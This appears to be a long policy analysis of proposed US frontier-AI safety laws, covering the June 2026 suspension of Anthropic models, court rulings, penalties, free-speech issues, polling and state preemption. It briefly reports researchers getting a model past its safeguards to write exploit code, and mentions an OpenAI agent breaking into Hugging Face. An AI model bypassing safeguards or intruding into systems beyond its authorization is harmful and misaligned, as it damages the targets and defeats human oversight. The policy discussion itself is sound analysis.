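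Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds the legal basis plausible, most clearly for the weights and arguably for specific dangerous outputs. But he notes that export controls hadn't traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every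 model the company tested could also produce the demonstration.

In Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks gave a very different account. Sacks described the technique as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

The dispute ended in a negotiated settlement. On 26 June the department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless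 coding requests more often. The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to new models, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

No court ruled on the order. Legion, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

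### Was it political?

There were good reasons to be suspicious of the June order. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the blacklisting had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and a remarkable contrast with the administration's hands-off approach to exporting AI models.

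But the complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before they decided to act, and Trump approved the decision soon afterward, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Officials who wanted to cripple the company could have kept the order in place longer. The known facts fit a hasty overreaction at least as well as a political attack. A written finding would have made it much easier to tell which it was.

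In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked what the evidence was, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem and what would end the restriction. Three of them, Obernolte, Franklin and Lieu, backed the FRONTIER or Kill Switch bills a month later. The FRONTIER Act addresses most of their questions by requiring each order to describe the danger, any fix that would remove it and the criteria for lifting the order. The Act also lets the Secretary restrict only certain uses or users, which might have kept Fable available to most customers.

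If Anthropic's account is right, Lutnick would have had trouble justifying a final order under the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't count publicly available help with a cyber weapon. But he could have kept both models offline with a provisional order. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, that order could have lasted 37 days, about twice as long as the real suspension.

Among the other proposals, the Kill Switch Act wouldn't have applied, because it covers a person getting around a model's safeguards only if serious harm follows. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have had to find that the Amazon report pointed to an imminent catastrophe. Requiring approval before release might have made no difference, since the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch and Amazon found the weakness afterward.

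The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, or none, could argue that this limit didn't apply. Congress should therefore require agencies to give written reasons whenever they restrict a frontier model under any law. It could also let the Secretary halt a model immediately for seven days, after which only a judge could extend the order.

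### One blacklisting, two rulings

The February blacklisting of Anthropic reached the courts. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk.

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic, which it supposedly considered a saboteur, immediately after those actions.

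In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, 2–1, under a different statute. This statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" how a product works, which the majority thought described Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The law in the California case instead requires a risk that "an adversary" will engage in sabotage or subversion. The Washington judges wrote that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They also rejected the company's free-speech and due-process claims, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

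Congress should define the trigger for halting a model precisely, because a loosely worded one can survive in one court even after another has found that the officials involved acted out of hostility. A company also can't count on quick relief from the courts. When the Washington court refused in April to pause the designation, it weighed military needs against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reports.

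### Fines and prison

| Proposal | Ordinary breach | Defying an order to halt | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $10 million per violation per day | Up to 10 years, for willfully defying an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day | $20 million a day | – |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | – | – | Up to 20 years |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | – | – |

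Under the SAFE and MONITOR bills, a developer's most immediate worry would be losing the ability to deploy its model.

These fines are small for the largest developers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, or about $1.1 billion a day. At that rate, it takes in $20 million in about 26 minutes and $1 million in just over a minute. Most of that revenue comes from advertising, but the same company would pay the fine. The fines would be a larger share of smaller developers' revenue, but $20 million a day would exceed the revenue only of a company that takes in less than $7.3 billion a year.

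The fines for ordinary breaches are the weakest. Suppose a company worth $900 billion, roughly Anthropic's valuation in June, hides a safety incident for 60 days while it prepares to sell shares. The FRONTIER Act would fine it at most $60 million for one late report. If disclosing the incident would have cut the company's value by 1%, hiding it protected $9 billion of that value. Securities law might add a much larger penalty, but only because the company was selling shares.

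A fine set as a share of revenue would deter large companies better than a fixed amount. The European Union's AI Act allows regulators to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which for Alphabet would be about $12 billion. Congress could set a similar maximum and save the highest fines for companies that hide a danger or lie about it.

The sanctions for defying an order to halt are more convincing because they go beyond fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could get a court injunction without showing irreparable harm. Executives who ignored the injunction could be held in contempt, and the Act's prison term would apply to anyone who willfully directed a violation of the emergency order. In June, Anthropic disabled both models within hours of a letter it considered unjustified, which suggests that a large company would comply.

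In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose civil fines for fraud in its own tribunal because the defendant had a right to a jury trial. The FRONTIER Act should avoid this problem because the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general must sue in court to collect its fines.

### Making developers pay for harm

The law could make a developer pay the people its model harms, instead of fining it for breaking a rule. Under *negligence*, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, they need only show that the model caused the harm. Either gives the developer a reason to deal with dangers that no regulator has thought of. The July FRONTIER text gives victims no new right to sue developers, but it leaves generally applicable state laws in place, so ordinary negligence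 suits could continue.

Liability works best for moderate harms. If an agent shut down a chain of hospitals and caused $200 million in losses, the hospitals could probably identify the developer, and the developer could pay. The harm would be far below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, so a lawsuit might be the only remedy.

A catastrophe could cause far more damage than any company can pay for. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analyzed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

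Suppose a model adds a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. At $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 trillion and the expected loss $50 billion a year. A developer worth $900 billion could lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $450 million a year. If a safeguard costing $1 billion a year halved the risk, it would save society an expected $25 billion a year but save the developer at most $225 million. A developer concerned only with its own losses wouldn't install it.

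Compulsory insurance would help a little, because insurers would inspect developers before covering them. But no insurer could cover $100 trillion. American nuclear operators must share the cost of a major accident under the Price-Anderson Act, and even their pool totals only about $16 billion.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil makes the more promising proposal that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the larger risk while they still can. A jury would have to estimate how close an accident came to being a catastrophe, which is as uncertain as the estimates the FRONTIER Act would require from verifiers. Victims would also have to prove that a particular model contributed to the harm, which may be impossible if the attacker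 used an open-weight model at home. Liability can usefully supplement safety requirements, but it can't replace them.

### Free speech

Companies would probably challenge any of these laws under the First Amendment, and the courts haven't settled whether an AI model's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case. Scholars disagree too. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects the output, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody is communicating through the output, since developers don't know what a model will produce.

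Courts could uphold a law against help with biological weapons even if Salib is wrong. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even though the advice was speech and the speakers wanted to promote peaceful aims. The case differs from one about AI because the ban covered help to groups the government had named, while a model usually answers strangers. The government's case would be stronger for detailed, tailored assistance than for general scientific information, which is another reason to define the danger by uplift.

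Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection. Courts have treated computer code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed restrictions aimed at what code does rather than what it expresses. Weights are harder to describe as expression than code is, because people can't read them the same way. A law that restricts weights because of what the model can do should face only intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

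Requiring approval before release is legally riskier than imposing penalties afterward, because courts are especially hostile to *prior restraints*, which stop speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that approved films had to decide quickly, go to court if it wanted to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof. If model outputs are speech, MONITOR's approval system might need the same protections, and the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would be vulnerable because they delay court review. The government would reply that it is regulating a dangerous product, as it does when it approves drugs. Strict deadlines and prompt access to a judge would make either kind of law easier to defend in court.

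Requiring companies to report on their models raises a separate First Amendment problem. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because those parts required the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI company might make the same objection to publishing its view of which risks are acceptable. Congress can reduce this legal risk by requiring companies to disclose facts, such as test results, incident dates and the safeguards in use, and to send their more subjective judgments to the regulator confidentially.

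### Vague terms and agency discretion

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it however they like. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that business regulation can be less precise than criminal law, partly because companies can ask the regulator what a rule means. A court would therefore probably not find "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" too vague to be the basis for an assessment.

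The superintelligence ban carries a 20-year prison sentence, so it needs a much clearer definition of what it covers. Under the current definition, a researcher can't easily know in advance whether a model will be covered. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its prison term applies only to people who willfully violate an order that names the model and describes the restriction. The superintelligence bill could do the same by having the new agency notify a company that its project is covered before criminal penalties apply.

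Congress can also leave technical standards to an agency, as long as it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applied that lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) to uphold a telephone subsidy program 6–3. The Court also allowed a private company to help run the program because the government kept the final say. That reasoning should help defend the role of the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, which recommend fixes but can't halt a model themselves.

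Agencies have more trouble in court when they claim sweeping new powers under old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, though Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. Both decisions would have helped a challenger to the June export order. They also strengthen the case for a new statute, because a court is more likely to uphold a halting power if Congress plainly granted it.

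Congress should therefore write the most important choices into the law itself. It could specify which harms count and the standard of care, and let CAISI decide which tests to use. A phrase such as "serious and immediate danger" would probably be enough for an emergency power, but the law should list the kinds of danger so that an official can't use that power against a model for giving unwelcome political answers.

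### Fair process and secret evidence

The Constitution doesn't always require a hearing before the government acts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld immediate orders to stop dangerous mining because operators could get a prompt review afterward. The mining law required officials to respond to a request for temporary relief within five days. The FRONTIER Act allows 30 days for a decision on a halted model, which is hard to justify when a model can lose much of its commercial value in a few months.

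The government also has to show that the emergency is real. The California court found that officials had shown no urgency that would excuse blacklisting Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond. Officials who issue a halt order should likewise explain why they couldn't wait a day or two for the company's answer. The FRONTIER Act requires a written explanation whenever the Secretary skips advance notice, and the other bills should include the same rule.

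A hearing can be useless if the government keeps its evidence secret, because a company can't correct errors it isn't allowed to see. The government may have good reasons for secrecy, since a report on how a model helped design a pathogen could help an attacker. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms. The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) without relying on the government's classified evidence.

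The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give the developer "all information" behind an order at the hearing, with no exception for classified material. This helps developers, but it might stop the Secretary from using the best intelligence about an attack. Congress could let lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence, while the company receives an unclassified summary detailed enough for it to respond. A judge could compare the summary with the classified evidence and decide whether it was fair.

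The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days, but customers might never find out why a model was unavailable for a month. The Secretary should have to publish at least the model's name, the kind of danger and the expiry date for each provisional order.

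## How much agreement there is on these requirements

Supporters of federal safety requirements often present them as common sense, and their best argument is a comparison with ordinary products. In his June essay, Amodei likens frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. Testing an airliner before it carries passengers is uncontroversial. Sponsors in both parties describe their bills in similarly modest terms. Hawley welcomes the administration's informal testing of models and would "like to put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trahan says her bill would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it" instead of inside the national security agencies.

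Company heads say much the same. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke publicly, within hours of one another, about keeping people in control of AI, and that the head of Microsoft AI called for regulation that week. Amodei argues that only a law can bind everyone, because one company can ruin a voluntary agreement by breaking it.

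Almost no one opposes the requirements about biological weapons and shutdown when they are stated as principles. Disagreement starts when a bill specifies who must prove what, who can stop a release, and what happens to state laws.

### What pollsters asked

Most of the public sides with the supporters. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The same month, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Even among Republicans, 61% wanted more.

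These questions measure general attitudes, and people who want "more regulation" may be thinking of jobs or deepfakes. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey with questions much closer to what the bills propose. It covered 1,007 likely voters, recruited from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June. Of these, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it.

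When asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% picked standards and 8% picked no regulation. The wording helped make standards more appealing, because the first option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of control, while the second put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. When the pollsters asked only about national-security testing of the most capable models, support was lower but still a clear majority, with 59% in favor and 23% opposed. Agree-or-disagree questions, like the one about the off switch, also tend to inflate agreement, because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement.

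The off-switch question didn't specify who would control the switch. Lieu and Moran would let the government order a shutdown. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy wants companies, not the government, to control the switch. The 86% could include supporters of either bill.

Public support isn't new either. By early 2025, well before the Hugging Face breach, 73% of Americans favored mandatory safety measures and government approval before release, while 7% preferred no regulation. These figures come from a poll the institute ran for Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. So a lack of public support can't explain why Congress hasn't acted. A better explanation is that voters care more about other issues. Navigator's respondents wanted Congress to prioritize AI, but behind inflation and the economy.

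The midterm exit polls are weaker evidence of agreement on these requirements than they may appear. Lau and colleagues read an NBC exit poll as close to a mandate on AI policy, because more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the figures as being about data centers, which 23% of voters called "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called a "major" factor. People oppose data centers for many reasons, including electricity prices and the environment, and those who do may have no view on who should audit a frontier model.

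### When the question names a cost

Support for safety rules could be shallow if people assume that the rules have no downsides. Several pollsters have tested this by including a downside or a competing goal in the question. Examples come from the AI Policy Institute, Fox News (*Voters say go slow on AI development*), Gallup (quoted in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo*, 2026) and Change Research (reported in Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

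| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% for rules |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead in AI might pass to China | Majority for stricter rules |
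| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe | 66% standards, 21% ban |

When poll questions mention China, more people still favor regulation than oppose it, but the parties are further apart. In the Change Research poll, Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats, but more of them favored it than opposed it.

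In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Respondents also preferred to slow AI development down, though very few wanted to stop it completely. Congress may have to choose between slowing development and outpacing China.

The drawbacks mentioned in these questions, such as slower development or a lost lead over China, also wouldn't affect most people immediately. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for nearly three weeks in June. Someone whose employer depended on one of them might feel differently about giving the government power to halt models, as might a patient told that a safety rule had delayed a drug.

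Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute offered respondents only a temporary ban or no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% chose the ban. Many people who choose a ban evidently want rules of some kind, so Sanders and Casar would probably lose much of their support if Congress seriously considered a strong safety law. Their bill also goes further than the ban in the poll, because it would ban superintelligence permanently.

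### Where the agreement ends

The table arranges the main positions in order of strictness. A dash means that the position is unclear.

| | Disclose | Test | Block | Limit self-improvement | Ban superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Voluntary | Voluntary | Has used existing powers | No | No |
| Thune and Cruz | In reported drafts | In reported drafts | In reported drafts | – | – |
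| Obernolte and Trahan, July text | Yes | Yes, for the largest developers | In emergencies | No | No |
| Trahan, November revision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disclosure and audits only | No |
| Sanders and Casar | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by waiting periods | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Not in its June blueprint | By capability thresholds | No |
| Google | Voluntary | Voluntary | – | DeepMind's head backed pacing | – |
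| Meta | Voluntary | Voluntary | – | – | – |
| Free-market institutes | Split | Split | Split | – | No |
| Safety campaigners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many | Some |

Almost everyone accepts disclosure and testing in some form, but the White House, Google and Meta have so far committed only to voluntary versions. The agreement is therefore narrower than the polls suggest, because it does not extend to making disclosure and testing mandatory.

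The White House has opposed one of the mildest duties in the table and used one of the strongest powers. In February its staff wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that they were "categorically opposed" to a state bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill mainly required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A Republican wrote it, and it cleared a House committee without dissent before it died in the Senate. Four months later the administration took two of Anthropic's models off the market. It resists a law that would bind companies, and perhaps itself, in advance. Roll Call reports that Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

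Thune calls the bill he is writing with Klobuchar the "right approach". Cruz, who is also working on it, was more doubtful in September and asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" If the reported drafts are accurate, both have gone further than the White House. Trahan said her bill with Obernolte should "just be the start".

Of the companies, Anthropic has moved the furthest. It backed transparency laws in 2025, when the dangers were less definite, and Amodei now writes that it is "time to go beyond transparency". OpenAI wants people to stay "in control of the future" but also wants companies and countries to keep competing, partly to prevent a concentration of power, according to Portfolio. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2023 that AI is "too important not to regulate". Meta has been the least willing to agree. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary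 code for general-purpose AI, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but Zuckerberg signed the White House accord a year later.

Free-market thinkers are split. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who has long argued that innovation should be "permitted by default", proposed in 2024 that Congress impose a "learning period" with no new AI agency, no licensing and few state rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Safety campaigners are also split. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants mandatory government standards, while the Future of Life Institute also campaigns against building superintelligence at all.

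The three demands therefore don't have equal support. A company or a Republican senator can easily back a working off switch. Far fewer back a limit on self-improvement, which would slow the leading companies even if nothing had gone wrong.

### Objections to binding rules

Trump has called the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson says that fears of AI wiping out humanity are overstated. Senator Thom Tillis (R-N.C.), who is retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but still wants the industry to take the lead. People have reason to support most of these requirements even if they don't believe AI will wipe out humanity. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and the administration itself considered Anthropic's models dangerous enough to restrict.

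A careful sceptic could point out that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe and that the best laboratory trial found AI gave novices little help. These objections matter more when a rule imposes a larger burden. A shutdown drill takes some engineers a few days, so it is worth requiring even if the danger turns out to be small. A 75-day wait for each new model might delay valuable research by months, so its supporters need much better evidence.

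Large technology companies have mostly fought frontier safety laws, though they are also commonly suspected of wanting rules to keep out small companies. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's first attempt at such a law. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He signed it anyway. OpenAI does have a commercial interest in common standards, since it says they would stop more cautious companies from falling behind. The suspicion is a good reason to exempt small firms and to have someone other than the companies write the standards, but it isn't a good reason to have no standards.

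Johnson's main argument is about China. "We cannot have a moratorium," he said in September, "because then we will lose our edge". This is a serious objection to a pause, and to long waiting periods if Chinese developers don't observe them too. It is a weak objection to requiring disclosure, secure model weights or a working off switch, because these take little time away from research. Stronger security would even protect the American lead, because a rival that steals a model's weights doesn't have to train its own.

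The administration's conduct also makes the argument harder to accept. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, its main chip for that market. Even so, hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would help Chinese AI far more than an annual audit of OpenAI would.

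Trump also says that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The June suspension shows that it has some, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI draws the opposite lesson from it in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Bullock writes that the government was caught by surprise and had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier models. Criminal law can punish someone who knowingly helps build a biological weapon, but a developer that releases a model without testing it properly usually doesn't know whom the model will help.

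### Objections that the rules do too little

Rules about catastrophes leave out most of what worries people about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, adults were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A parent might care more about chatbots that talk to children about sex.

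Congress can pass a narrow law now and deal with jobs and children separately, and a bill that covered everything would probably be even harder to pass. But this argument works only if the narrow law leaves other protections in place. If it also cancels state laws on child safety, people who care about children lose those protections and get nothing in return.

Some people who fear catastrophe think basic rules could make matters worse by creating false confidence. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he said that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers the largest models but requires less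 of their developers, so the worry evidently wasn't decisive.

This criticism is fair for laws that require only disclosure. Bullock writes that Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory terms. A reader who knew only that xAI complied with the law might think it had done more.

Bullock answers that even a weak federal law would begin the work of building a competent regulator. If AI becomes a grave threat to national security within a few years, only the federal government will have the money, expertise and authority to respond, and it can't build that regulator in a few weeks. This is a good argument for a weak law that Congress can strengthen later, but it is much less convincing if the law also stops the states from acting in the meantime.

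### The fight over state laws

*Preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, has divided people who agree on almost everything a frontier safety law should require. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a debate held on 1 December. A Republican state lawmaker from Utah, the head of CCIA and the director of a privacy group all said that AI needs more oversight, but they disagreed about whether a national law should override state laws.

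Earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws offered very little in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a 10-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but offered a real federal system of audits and incident reports in exchange.

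Bullock thought the draft contained by far the best federal framework proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good. He expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, however it was worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. A state rule on how a chatbot may talk to children could fail in the same way if a company could obey it only by changing how it trains the model.

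He worried more about laws that states haven't written yet. As models become more dangerous, states would probably pass stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and the draft would have blocked them. Congress passes AI laws so rarely that the country might have been stuck with rules designed for the models of 2026. Bullock would have accepted federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents if they replaced only state rules on the same subjects. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the freeze, warning that technology companies would "weaponize" it in court.

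The July FRONTIER text comes close to Bullock's trade. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would protect generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people that use AI, and state protections for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trahan's November revision goes further by setting a federal floor, so states could exceed the federal requirements and only weaker state laws would be preempted.

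The three versions would probably treat the same state laws quite differently.

| State measure | June draft | July text | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audits of frontier developers | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed if more protective |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Idaho's child-safety rules for chatbots | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
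| California's proposed cap on computing power for AI-run research | Blocked | Allowed, though its reporting rules might not be | Allowed |

The last row matters most for self-improvement. The July text does not directly address it, so states would have been free to regulate it, whereas under the June draft nobody would have regulated it for three years.

Industry's case for a single standard is stronger for AI in general than for frontier safety. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially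 identical, so complying with all three can't be much of a burden for a company the size of Google.

One problem with a floor is that somebody has to decide which law is "more protective". A state law might have tougher audits than the federal one but a later deadline for reporting incidents. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by comparing the laws one duty at a time, so that a company would follow the tougher audit rule and the earlier reporting deadline.

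Voters mostly want states to keep some power to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16% would bar states from regulating it, 50% would let them act until Congress does, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. The largest group's view fits either the July text or a floor, since both begin with Congress acting. Likely Democratic primary voters are less willing to let Congress displace the states. In a Hart Research poll of 3,011 of them in six early-voting states, 76% wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI alongside the federal government, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*.

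Obernolte has long wanted preemption, and he accepted strict federal duties to get it. A federal floor that states can exceed removes most of what he gained, which is probably why he hasn't joined Trahan's revision.

### Why nothing passed in September

September 2026 looked like the best chance yet for a federal law. Company heads were asking for a slowdown, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week.

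The push largely stalled within days. On 14 September Trump posted that AI needed no guardrails other than himself. The next day Johnson said that companies "can self-police". Several Republican senators told Roll Call that AI regulation wasn't discussed in depth at their weekly lunch. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no proposal ready for a vote and noted that little time remained before the election. Thune didn't know whether his own bill would get "any traction".

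Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them.

Trump's opposition probably mattered most. Republicans controlled the calendar in both chambers, and their leaders had little reason to force a vote against their president seven weeks before an election. Congress also didn't have a bill ready. Thune and Klobuchar hadn't released their text, Cantwell wasn't part of their talks, and preemption had turned some Democrats and safety advocates against the FRONTIER Act. The voluntary accord that Trump and the six executives signed that month also gave hesitant members a reason to wait.

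### What the new Congress changes

From January, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes, but they haven't settled who will be in charge of AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Disputes like this can easily delay a bill by months.

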